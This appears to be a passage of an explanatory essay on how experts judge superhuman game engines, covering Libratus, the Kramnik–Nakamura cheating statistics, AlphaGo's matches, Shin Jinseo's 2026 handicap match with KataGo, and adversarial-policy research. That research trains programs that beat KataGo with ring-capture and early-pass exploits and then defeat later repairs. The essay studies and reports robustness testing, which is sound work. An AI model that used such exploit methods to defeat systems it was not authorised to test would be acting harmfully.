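A program can produce this feeling without seeing the other player's cards. Les told GeekWire that Libratus made unusually sized bets, up to five times the pot. A player facing a bet of five times the pot on the last round has to risk five units to win six, so calling breaks even if the bet is a bluff 5 times in 11. If the program bluffs at about that rate, he will be wrong roughly half the time whether he calls or folds. He keeps folding to bluffs and calling when the program has a strong hand, and after a few hundred hands it is natural to feel that the program knows his cards.

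Libratus also changed during the match. *Libratus* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes three parts of the program: a rough strategy for the whole game computed in advance, a method that works out a more detailed strategy during each hand, and a module that improves the advance strategy in response to how opponents play. The professionals planned to find weaknesses and attack them, but the third part kept fixing the ones they found. Chou said he was most surprised by the program's ability to "learn every day". A player who did not know about the module might have suspected that somebody was tampering with the program overnight.

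Kim's feeling was easier to check than Kasparov's suspicion, because a player who can see the opponent's cards never needs to call the last bet of a hand with worse cards or fold better ones. Anyone with a full record of the hands, including both players' hidden cards, could count how often Libratus made these mistakes. A cheating program could make some of them deliberately as cover, but each would cost it money, and to hide the cheating completely it would have to give up most of what it gained.

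The organisers also dealt every hand twice with the cards swapped, so that Libratus played one professional with the same cards that another professional held against it. This removed much of the luck of the deal and let the players compare how the program and a colleague had played the same cards. The p-value alone could not have settled Kim's question, since a program that saw its opponents' cards would also have won by far more than luck could explain.

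Secret human help would not have been a plausible explanation for Libratus's success in this match either. In 1997 a grandmaster could still have corrected some of Deep Blue's mistakes, but Libratus was beating four of the world's best poker players at once, and it is hard to think of anyone whose advice would have improved its play.

### Nakamura's 46 games

Chess engines are now so much stronger than people that the usual suspicion is that a person is getting help from an engine, rather than the reverse. In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, drew attention to 46 online games, played with three minutes per player, in which Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, won 45 and drew the other. Kramnik wrote that everyone would find this interesting and called for an investigation of how probable it was. According to *Professor Finds Nakamura's Winning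 Streaks Statistically Normal, Kramnik Dismisses It*, a report on Chess.com, where the games took place, he did not explicitly accuse Nakamura of cheating, but many people thought he had. Nakamura replied that Kramnik had picked 46 games out of more than 3,500.

Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, object that Kramnik reasoned from how unlikely the run was for an honest player. That is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of the evidence if someone is innocent with the chance that they are innocent given the evidence. The ratings gave Nakamura about an 89 percent chance of winning each game, so the chance of exactly 45 wins in 46 was

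$$46 \times 0.8916^{45} \times 0.1084 \approx 0.029$$

They took the base rate from Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, who estimated that 1 in 10,000 players cheats online. They also assumed that a cheat would always produce such a run, which is the assumption least favourable to Nakamura. By Bayes' rule, the odds that he was honest are 10,000 × 0.0286, or 286 to 1, which is a probability of 99.65 percent. If 1 player in 500 cheats, the probability falls to 93.5 percent.

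Both base rates are guesses. Anand's may refer to the share of games that involve cheating rather than the share of players who cheat, because the newspaper headline that the paper reproduces continues "But there are millions of games".

Estimates of the chance of the run also differ. Rosenthal (2025), in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, put it at 1 in 521, about fifteen times lower than Maharaj and colleagues did. He fitted his own curves for wins and draws to 293,047 games by seven top players. He also required the one game that Nakamura did not win to be a draw, whereas Maharaj and colleagues allowed a loss as well. Chess.com's chief executive had asked him for the analysis and supplied the data. If his figure replaces theirs in the calculation and 1 player in 500 cheats, the probability that Nakamura was honest drops to 49 percent.

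That alarming result comes from treating the 46 games as though they were the only ones Nakamura had played. Rosenthal had 57,421 of his games. He simulated all of them 10,000 times, using the real opponents and ratings, and in about a quarter of the simulations there were at least eleven streaks as unlikely as the disputed one. An honest player with Nakamura's record is therefore almost certain to have at least one, and finding it is hardly evidence of anything. The table combines the two papers' figures to show how much this matters:

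| Chance of the evidence if he is honest | Honest, if 1 in 10,000 cheat | Honest, if 1 in 500 cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9%, from Maharaj and colleagues | 99.65% | 93.5% |
| 1 in 521, from Rosenthal | 95% | 49% |
| Nearly 100%, for at least one such streak in all his games | 99.99% | 99.8% |

Nakamura's defence was thus better than Maharaj and colleagues allow. They reject it because, under the likelihood principle in statistics, an analyst may ignore the rule for deciding when to stop collecting data. But Kramnik had instead selected a run because it was extreme, so the chance of the evidence has to include the chance of finding such a run somewhere.

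Kramnik dismissed Rosenthal's study and posted two videos criticising it. One objection was that it mixed games at different speeds. Rosenthal repeated the analysis using only Nakamura's 35,449 three-minute games. This time, 46 percent of the simulations contained a streak at least as unlikely as Nakamura's least likely real streak, compared with 45 percent before. Kramnik also wanted the curves fitted without Nakamura's own games. When Rosenthal did this, the curve for expected scores hardly changed.

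Because Rosenthal calculated the expected results from Nakamura's own rating, the study could not rule out steady cheating. A player who had cheated steadily for years would have a rating that reflected it, so his streaks would look normal. This limitation does not undermine Rosenthal's conclusion that the streaks are not evidence of cheating.

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, treat the episode as the standard example of a false positive and note that Chess.com's fair play team ran nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. Chess.com has an interest in the result, and Turk and Polson's simulations show that a clean report can be weak evidence of fair play. Over a match of 40 simulated games, their detector almost never caught a player who used an engine for 5 of his 40 moves per game, though it caught 79 percent of those who used one for 12.

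The concordance rate can miss even more. Turk and Polson started from simulated honest games at the level of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, in which 47 percent of moves matched the engine's first choice. They then rearranged the moves so that the best ones fell in the hardest positions, to imitate a player who consults an engine only when he needs it. The concordance rate stayed at 47 percent, so a test based on it could not distinguish these games from the honest ones. Their own test, based on when the good moves occur, caught 61 percent of these simulated cheats over 40 games.

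On 3 July 2026 the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation, banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over statements about David Navara, the late Daniel Naroditsky and others. It found him responsible for bullying and for false or unjustified public accusations, among other violations, but dismissed charges relating to his honesty and integrity. FIDE's announcement does not name Nakamura. The commission did not rule on whether Kramnik's method of detecting cheats works, because he had not fully disclosed it.

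Kramnik appealed within days, alleging repeated procedural violations (Алешин, *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*, 2026). The Court of Arbitration for Sport set a hearing for 4 December 2026 (RIA Novosti, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*, 2026). Kramnik has also said he is suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages.

### What a famous case is worth

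Kasparov, Kim and Kramnik were all among the best in the world at their games, so great skill evidently does not protect a player from awe or suspicion. But these cases cannot show how common such reactions are, because people remember them for being unusual, which is also why Kramnik noticed those 46 games. Nobody would have told a story about a professional who saw a strange computer move and played on unaffected. The cases are even weaker evidence of whether these reactions affected the results. We cannot know how Kasparov would have played the second game of 1997 if he had never seen the rook go to d1, and Libratus would probably have beaten Kim whatever he believed about it.

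## Case reports from Go, 2016 to 2026

Like Kasparov, Lee Sedol relied on out-of-date knowledge of the machine. In October 2015 AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Lee, a much stronger player than Fan, judged the program by those games and predicted that he would beat it 5–0 or 4–1. But DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, trained it for another five months, and Lee lost 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016.

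### Move 37

Lee lost the first game on 9 March. In the second, a day later, AlphaGo played Black, and on move 37 it made a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone on the side nearer the centre. Players usually make this move against a stone on the third line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth. This let Lee push along the fourth line and take the territory underneath, which most teachers would have called too generous. In return AlphaGo got stones facing the centre, which would make up for the lost territory only if it could use them later.

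Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank commentating in English, called the move very strange. His co-host, Chris Garlock, said he had thought it was a mistake. Redmond then admitted he didn't know whether it was good or bad. Fan Hui, who had been helping DeepMind since his defeat, also found it odd at first. As he worked out how the stone worked with Black's other stones, he changed his mind, called it beautiful and said it was "not a human move". Lee took between twelve and fifteen minutes to reply, depending on the account, which was at least a tenth of his two hours for the game.

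Redmond's answer was the most reasonable at the time. He did not understand the move well enough to judge it himself, and the program had just beaten Lee, so he had little reason to be confident either way.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, later checked the program's figures for move 37. The network that proposed moves had learned from human games, and it estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. That number only measures how unlike human play the move was, though people often quote it as a measure of genius. Most legal moves in any position also get tiny probabilities, because they are terrible. Move 37 was unusual because the program's search came to prefer it anyway.

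The search formula given earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose a search has made 10,000 playouts. It has spent 6,000 of them on a favourite with an initial probability of 30 percent, and none on a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The second term of the formula, which rewards exploration, is then

$$k\times 0.3\times\frac{100}{6001}\approx 0.005k \qquad\text{and}\qquad k\times 0.0001\times\frac{100}{1}=0.01k$$

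for the favourite and the neglected move respectively. The neglected move now has the larger bonus, so the search will try it unless its assumed value is clearly lower. If the first results are good, the search will keep coming back to it.

Later engines generally rate the move as sound, so Fan Hui's revised opinion was better than his first. But the move did not decide the game by itself. An Younggil, a Korean professional who annotated the game, called the move "rare and intriguing" and praised Lee's reply. He thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. Lee resigned after 211 moves.

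### Lee's wedge and AlphaGo's collapse

By 13 March Lee had lost the first three games, and so the match. In the fourth he played White, and on move 78 he wedged a stone between black ones in the centre. AlphaGo's network had put the chance of a human finding this move, too, at about 1 in 10,000. The Chinese champion Gu Li called it the "hand of God". 羊城晚报 still uses that name in its report on the first game of the 2026 match, and explains that the move lay outside AlphaGo's calculations and confused the program.

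The trouble took a while to show:

| Move | What happened |
|---|---|
| 78 | Lee plays the wedge |
| 79 | AlphaGo gives the wrong reply, with its estimated chance of winning at about 70 percent |
| 87 | The estimate drops sharply |
| 87–101 | AlphaGo plays a run of very bad moves |
| 92 | Lee has taken the lead, according to published commentary |
| 105 | AlphaGo makes what An considered the final losing move |
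| 180 | AlphaGo resigns |

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo had become confused on move 87 and that his team was in trouble. Afterwards he traced the mistake to move 79. He added that when he wrote about what AlphaGo "thought", he just meant the output of its value network.

For eight moves, the people with the best view of the machine saw a number that was far too high. The network that had misjudged the position also produced the number, so it could not reveal the error. Commentators had no such number and had to judge the moves from 87 onwards by eye. Three days earlier, a move that looked like a mistake had turned out to be good, so it was reasonable for them to hesitate before calling the new ones errors.

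Someone who knew how the program worked had an advantage here. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, recognised moves 87 to 101 as typical mistakes of programs that use this type of search. When such a program is losing, it may make a pointless threat because it wins if the opponent fails to answer. Suppose its chance of winning is 15 percent. A threat would cost it a point and lower that chance to 14 percent, but in the quick, partly random rollouts that AlphaGo used for part of its evaluation, the opponent ignores the threat 3 percent of the time and loses. The program's estimate after the threat is

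$$0.03\times 1+0.97\times 0.14\approx 0.166$$

so it makes the threat. Lee would never have ignored it. An observer who knew this could recognise the moves as errors without reading out anything on the board.

Lee's wedge also looks less impressive than its name suggests, now that later analysis by professionals and engines has found that the right reply defeats it. It worked because AlphaGo missed that reply, much as a handicap move works against a weaker player. It was still an excellent practical choice in a bad position.

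### Games won by half a point

AlphaGo's slack-looking moves also confused people when it was ahead. Suppose it leads by eight points and has a 96 percent chance of winning. It can raise that chance to 99 percent by giving up three points to strengthen a group that is already nearly safe. This is the right move for a program that maximizes its probability of winning. A commentator who counts points sees a three-point mistake and a shrinking lead, and may think the human is catching up.

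After enough such choices, a game whose winner was never in doubt can end with a tiny margin. In May 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a newer version of AlphaGo, and he lost the closest game by half a point, according to Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*. Nate Morse recalled in his interview with Lantz that people still gave Ke a chance before the match, though Morse thinks Ke could not have won a single game. Anyone who concluded from the half-point margin that Ke had nearly won would have made the same error.

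Lantz had made a different mistake. He saw the slack moves as a deep insight, almost a moral lesson, that people try to crush their opponents when they only need to win by a little. Morse replied that humans count points because they can't work out a win rate in their heads, and would use one if they could. AlphaGo played with restraint because its engineers had told it to maximise its chance of winning, and the restraint disappeared with KataGo. Lantz told Morse that he was no longer so sure of his lesson.

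### The terms of the 2026 match

When Shin Jinseo played KataGo in July 2026, he placed two black stones on the board before the program's first move. KataGo, playing White, got half a point in compensation instead of the usual seven or so. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong report based on Yonhap's coverage, put Shin's starting lead at 18.5 points.

Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, ran on four consumer graphics cards and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Players could resign only when at least 30 points behind or after losing a large group. A similar rule would have kept Kasparov playing in the position he resigned in 1997.

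According to 信報, Shin began the third game with a win rate of 99 percent. 羊城晚报 had reported before the second game that he had never beaten AI with two stones in training and had only had a chance with three. Morse told Lantz that professionals who take two stones from FineArt, another strong program, lose about nine games in ten. Those are casual games at a minute a move, but that can't explain such a large gap between their results and the 99 percent figure. The 99 percent estimates Shin's chance of winning if both sides play like an engine from then on. A viewer who read it as his actual chance would have greatly overestimated him.

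### One loss and two wins

Shin told reporters after the first game, on 17 July, that the third move had taken him completely by surprise. He said two moves had wiped out everything he had prepared, and he had felt like asking to start again. He had hoped to keep a lead of about 13 points into the middle of the game and so reach the endgame.

According to 羊城晚报, Shin played carefully after that and avoided fights. He made no clear mistake in the opening, but his lead slowly shrank. On move 90 he made a slightly inaccurate push, and KataGo exploited it at once. Shin now had to kill a group of white stones in the centre, and engines are extremely good at saving such groups. Hong Min-pyo, the head coach of the Korean national team, said on air that a win was almost impossible. The attack failed and Shin lost a large group of his own.

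For the second game, on 19 July, he chose the "flying knife", a long and notoriously complicated corner sequence, or joseki. Its known moves fill a large part of the board, which leaves the stronger side less room to catch up. Morse explained to Lantz that this worked so well because KataGo evaluated the corner as a difficult fight in which Shin would go wrong. KataGo has no information about whether its opponent is human or has memorised anything, and Shin had already learned the answers from it.

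The middle of the game was harder for Shin, who said afterwards that he had briefly believed he was losing and had made himself calm down before he found the right move, according to 羊城晚报. He won by 4.5 points after 4 hours and 50 minutes. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) gives the length as 290 moves, while 羊城晚报 gives it as 299.

On 21 July KataGo opened with a stone at a point in the upper left corner that it had not used before. Shin answered solidly and won by 11.5 points in 221 moves. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits a strategy of taking territory and avoiding fights. Morse thinks Shin made no move in that game that anyone would call wrong. Shin gave up about seven points of his lead over the whole game, some of them on purpose because he preferred a simpler position to the extra points.

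Live in the Future puts KataGo's margin over Shin at more than 18 points in the first game, 13.5 in the second and 7 in the third, and concludes that the gap between them depends on how aggressively he plays. But the first game ended in a resignation, so it has no margin. The other two figures don't distinguish points that Shin chose to give up from points that KataGo took from him. The article itself acknowledges that three games are far too few.

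### Was the handicap mode on?

KataGo's handicap mode was very probably off during the match. Morse, who had talked a good deal with KataGo's creator, David Wu, during the event, told Lantz that it was off. He also reported that the sponsors were thinking of turning it on the following year, which would make no sense if it had already been on. According to Live in the Future, Shin said after the last game that KataGo would not take "low-probability gambits" even when it was behind, and the handicap mode exists to produce more aggressive play of that sort.

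The move itself, however, is evidence that the organisers had turned the mode on. KataGo's search has a small random element, so the program could have come up with the move in its normal mode, but Morse called this "astoundingly unlikely". Suppose, using invented figures, that such an opening has a 1 in 20 chance with the mode on and a 1 in 10,000 chance with it off. The move is then 500 times as likely with the mode on, and someone who had thought there was a 10 percent chance that it was on should raise that to 98 percent.

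Morse's guess was sensible. According to Morse, KataGo switches to its handicap network whenever the operator marks the game as a handicap game, so a viewer who knew the program well had more reason than most to expect that mode to be on.

Even with the mode on, KataGo would have been exploiting a weaker copy of itself, not Shin in particular. In *KataGo new run*, a 2020 forum thread, KataGo's developer noted that this "weak player" is still far stronger than most amateurs. A move that is difficult for the weaker copy may not be difficult for a professional who has spent years memorising KataGo's openings, as the second game showed.

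### Four versions of the first game

People have explained Shin's defeat in ways that do not fit together:

| Account | How Shin played | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 羊城晚报, on the day | Carefully, avoiding fights | His lead shrank, and a slip on move 90 forced him to attack |
| Morse, the following month | Too defensively, then too aggressively | He believed KataGo was playing to exploit him |
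| Live in the Future, after the match | He launched an early counterattack | He fought a machine that is better at fighting |
| Shin, after the match | He copied AI moves | Copying led to heavy fighting |

The first two accounts agree that Shin was cautious at first and attacked later, when he had little choice. Live in the Future puts the counterattack early, which contradicts the report from the day of the game, and it also gets the date of the second game wrong. Its explanation for the loss changes too. Near the start of the piece it says Shin "reverted to instinct", but by the end it says he lost because he was playing as KataGo had taught him.

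Shin said that copying AI moves had led to "frequent, easy losses". He lost only once in the match, so he was more likely describing his training games than this game.

Morse is the only source for the claim that Shin believed KataGo was out to exploit him, and introduced it with "I think he said". Shin told reporters that day that he had lost his preparation and his composure. In a report on the third game, 천 likewise blames an unexpected early move and mentions no theory about the machine. A surprise can badly shake a player who has no view about the reason for it. Shin may well have said more in another interview, but the evidence that the move upset him is much better than the evidence that he thought it was a trap.

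It is also unclear whether caution was his mistake. He avoided fights in the third game too, and everyone praised his discipline. He had never won with two stones in training, so he was likely to lose the first game whatever KataGo played on move 3. If the belief did harm, it probably made him give up points in places where doing so didn't simplify the game. Checking that would require comparing the game move by move with his others.

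Shin said the match had taught him to build the board in his own style instead of trying to imitate AI, and 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) made this its headline. Yet he won the second game with an opening whose answers he had learned from KataGo. He used what the engine had taught him about particular positions but avoided the complicated ones it tends to play into. That makes sense for a player who has an 18-point lead and handles complications less well than the engine. KataGo chooses moves that it can follow up, and a person who copies one without being able to find the follow-up may be worse off than with a plainer move of his own.

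### What ten years with engines changed

Garlock first thought move 37 was somebody's mistake. Ten years later, Morse's first thought was that move 3 had a purpose, and that a particular software setting had caused it. By then, strong players had stopped expecting programs to blunder in the opening and had learned enough about the software to make such a guess. Morse's guess was wrong, but it was a better kind of guess because Wu or the organisers could confirm or refute it in a sentence.

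During the 2016 match, only DeepMind could see AlphaGo's evaluations, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 came out afterwards. By 2026, anyone could also run the program itself, KataGo, on Shin's games while he was playing them. This made move 3 more puzzling, because people who know how an engine normally plays can tell exactly how abnormal a move is without knowing why it was played.

Practice with engines helped Shin far more than it helped the onlookers. Lee had a handful of old games to study, while Shin had worked daily for years with the program he was about to face. But Shin and his colleagues had also learned to expect to lose fights against it. Morse described the usual experience of fighting an AI as having "already lost, you just don't know it yet". Shin survived such a fight in the second game, which Morse says nobody had done before. Judging by the games against FineArt, the belief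 is mostly right, but it is hard to correct if players avoid every fight.

The shock was much the same for both players. Lee spent a tenth of his time on his reply to move 37, and Shin wanted to restart the game. Shin had played far more games against superhuman programs than Lee had, but one unfamiliar move still upset him.

The public may have formed the wrong belief from Shin's recovery. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out the two-stone handicap. Shin said that nobody can currently beat AI on even terms. He told reporters that he had not beaten AI but was convinced he had narrowed the gap (김, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*). His two wins give this some support, since he had always lost with that handicap in training, but the time limits may also have helped him.

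What Shin learned about KataGo's tendency to avoid risky moves may soon be out of date. The sponsors want to hold the match every year, and Morse says that in 2027 they may let the program calculate during Shin's turns and switch on the handicap mode.

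## Tests of the engines: how often superhuman play is badly wrong

In 2022, a player who estimated KataGo's error rate by running deeper searches on its moves from ordinary games would probably have found few serious errors, and would have missed the program's worst fault. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others describe training a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo. They found two that they believe nobody had exploited before, even though professionals and amateurs had studied with KataGo since 2019.

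### A simple way to beat KataGo

Their program, the adversary, learned by repeatedly playing KataGo, which stayed the same throughout. During its search, the adversary could query KataGo's network for its next move but could not see the network's weights.

The first adversary won on a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while behind under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo's network played without search. But the trick worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all, and a rule against early passing stopped it completely.

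Wang's team added that rule and trained a second adversary, which exposed a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger and deal with it, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late and loses the whole ring.

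| KataGo's playouts per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 playouts, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Ten million playouts is about 2,400 times as much search and takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, yet KataGo still lost most of its games at that setting. A longer search by the same network is a very poor check in such positions.

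Training this adversary took 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo, so the fault was hard to find, but it is much easier to exploit. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, whereas Shin had a head start of two himself. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

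Amateurs beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A program that is stronger than people on average can therefore be weaker than they are in some positions. There was good reason to expect otherwise, because a program that trains against itself should exploit its own weaknesses until none are left, and there is a proof that this works for idealised versions of the training. In practice, KataGo trained against another KataGo that had not learned to attack rings of stones, so this weakness remained.

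In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture, so an onlooker would have had little warning. AlphaGo's estimate had misled onlookers in much the same way during its fourth game against Lee. The Guangzhou newspaper's advice, that an AI which leaves an unsettled group undefended almost certainly has an answer ready, would have been wrong here. A weak amateur who thought the ring was in trouble would have been right, but an admirer of the AI would have talked him out of it.

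Checking with a second engine may not help either. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should not win any games against these programs. People have also used the attack by hand to beat both programs and FineArt. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) still uses KataGo for its measurements and cross-checks it against Leela Zero. The cross-check is a sensible precaution against faults peculiar to one program, but both programs can misjudge positions that contain a ring of stones.

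### Three repairs, and what got past them

KataGo's developer began to repair the fault in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's training games from positions with a ring under attack. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against a version that used only 32 playouts a move. Wang's team then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary won 47 percent of games when the program used 4,096 playouts a move.

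Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later versions of KataGo and tried two repairs of their own. In the first, they trained KataGo over nine rounds, and in each round an adversary learned to beat KataGo before KataGo learned to beat the adversary. In the second, they trained a new Go program that used a transformer, the design behind chatbots, instead of the usual convolutional network. KataGo's developer had suggested that rings might fool convolutional networks because these networks learn to judge whether a group is safe by looking at local patterns, which fail on larger groups. The new program played at about the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals.

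After each repair, they trained a fresh adversary:

| Program | Playouts per move | New ring attack's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer's result makes the developer's explanation unlikely. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is the self-play training all these programs share, though they can't rule out a weakness of neural networks in general.

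The new attacks were mostly variations on the old one, with a longer ring or a smaller group inside it. A person would find each equally easy to defend against. The networks seem to have learned to handle the particular rings they had met without learning what makes a ring dangerous. One adversary found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This trick won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 playouts, well above the 64 at which the researchers consider it superhuman, but was less effective against deeper search.

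The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attack on the December 2023 version won only 27 percent of games when KataGo had 65,536 playouts. One adversary trained against the nine-round version won 81 percent of games against 512 playouts but 4 percent against 4,096. Finding attacks also took the researchers 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so they think that training on a much larger collection of attacks might still work.

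The newest version the researchers attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo has kept training since, and its win rate against a new adversary in 2026 could be much better. But by early 2024 its developer had already added two of the researchers' latest attacks to its training, and another round of attack still succeeded, so we can't safely assume that the version Shin played had no such weakness.

### Chess positions with a proven answer

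For chess positions with few pieces, an endgame tablebase is a better check on an engine's play than another engine. It lists every position up to a certain number of pieces, with the result under perfect play. Programmers build it backwards from checkmate. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. Programmers apply these rules repeatedly until no more positions can be marked as won or lost, and the remaining positions are draws.

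*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses tables for six pieces, because a full set for seven takes up more than a hundred terabytes. It applies them to positions from millions of recorded games to count human mistakes without relying on anyone's opinion. Even the best players in the world still make mistakes in these endings. The difficulty of the position predicted mistakes better than the player's skill or the time available, so a grandmaster's overall record, like an engine's, is a poor guide to how well they will play a particular position.

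The position in which Kasparov resigned against Deep Blue had far too many pieces for any such table. But a forced checkmate is also a proof, and it can be used to check an engine's judgment when more pieces are on the board. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) gives an example in which a player can sacrifice the queen and force mate. Without search, a chess network estimated an 82.3 percent chance of losing and a 12.3 percent chance of winning. For the position after the sacrifice, it estimated a 100 percent chance of winning. After each of the other moves listed in the paper, it estimated at least a 99 percent chance of losing. The network's first estimate was badly wrong, but looking one move ahead was enough to correct it, whereas millions of playouts were often not enough to correct the errors in the ring positions.

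Without a proof, an engine's mistake may stay hidden until a stronger engine finds it. Stockfish 8 was the leading chess engine when DeepMind tested its program AlphaZero against it. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) shows a position from one of those games where a later version of Stockfish marks Stockfish 8's move as a crucial mistake. An observer at the time who checked the move with the best Stockfish available would have been using the same program that played it.

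With a tablebase, a person can also be certain a move is right without understanding it, because the table gives the result but not the reason. Some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves against the best defence, and it is hard to see what reason anyone could give for most of those moves except that they are in the table. The strangeness of such a move is no evidence against it, because the table's error rate in these positions is zero.

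### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Nothing like a tablebase exists for checking most chatbot answers, but researchers can test chatbots on questions whose answers are obvious. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 such questions to 18 language models. For one question, the models see a picture of coffee mugs and have to say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

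The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but they passed an average of only 85.8 percent of the question families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that passing a family requires sixteen correct answers, four to each of its four variants.

Small error rates add up over sixteen answers, so some drop was inevitable. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8 percent on single tries. If its mistakes were spread evenly and at random, it would pass

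$$0.978^{16}\approx 0.70$$

of the families. It passed 92.4 percent. Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a few families, while in most of the others it is almost perfectly reliable. This is good news for anyone who can find out which families those are. Kelly and colleagues supply part of the answer, since 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

The concentration of mistakes also matters for longer tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96 to 98 percent accuracy can fail most tasks with many steps. At 97 percent accuracy per step, the chance of getting every step right falls below half after 23 steps, but only if the mistakes are random. A long task is much safer if the model always gets that kind of step right, and a short task may be riskier if it involves counting things in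 even one picture.

The comparison with KataGo has limits. In every family, each of the five best models answered all four variants correctly at least once in four tries. They could do the tasks but sometimes made mistakes, so asking again may reveal an error. KataGo, by contrast, misjudged its rings repeatedly. People also have less of an advantage on the exam. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below the best models, even though the exam includes only seed questions that at least three of four raters got right.

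The scores also don't measure how often models err in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Someone who asks a chatbot ordinary questions will presumably see fewer mistakes on easy ones than the exam suggests.

### Which error rates an observer can estimate

Endgame tablebases give the correct result for every chess ending with up to seven pieces, so researchers can measure an engine's error rate in those endings exactly. In chess positions with more pieces, and in Go, a longer search or a stronger engine will find some of the errors. The resulting error rate is a minimum, since the longer search or stronger engine may make the same errors.

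*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes a way to find errors without a judge. Swapping the colours in a chess position and flipping the board to match does not change the value for the player to move. An engine that scores the two positions differently must be wrong about at least one of them, even if nobody knows which. The paper shows Leela Chess Zero failing checks of this general kind. This method too gives only a minimum for the number of errors, because an engine that makes the same mistake in both positions will pass.

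The win rate of the best attack on a known weakness shows how much damage the weakness can do, not how often the engine errs per move. If KataGo makes 120 moves in a game and loses because of a single error, its error rate is less than 1 percent per move.

Weaknesses that nobody has found yet are hard to test for. Suppose dangerous rings come up in 1 ordinary game in 10,000. A player who checks 1,000 games has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing one. If she finds none, she can reasonably conclude that they occur in fewer than about 0.3 percent of ordinary games. She will be right, but an opponent who knows the trick can still produce one in nearly every game.

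Someone who studies openings with KataGo can therefore start by assuming a low error rate, because nobody is choosing those positions to exploit the program's weaknesses. That rate no longer applies if she uses KataGo to judge positions chosen by someone trying to fool it, and the only figures she has for that case come from attacks already found.

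## Game records: what professionals did once they had the engines

Professional Go players have studied with superhuman engines since 2017, and researchers can replay nearly every serious game they have played. Tournament rules forbid engines during play, so the records show what players remembered or understood when they could not consult one.

Three large studies compare these games with earlier ones. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021, 5.8 million moves in all. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) scored the first 30 moves of 24,973 games played by 1,241 players from 2015 to 2019. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counted the corner patterns that professionals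 chose in nearly 70,000 games from 2003 to 2021.

### How to score a move

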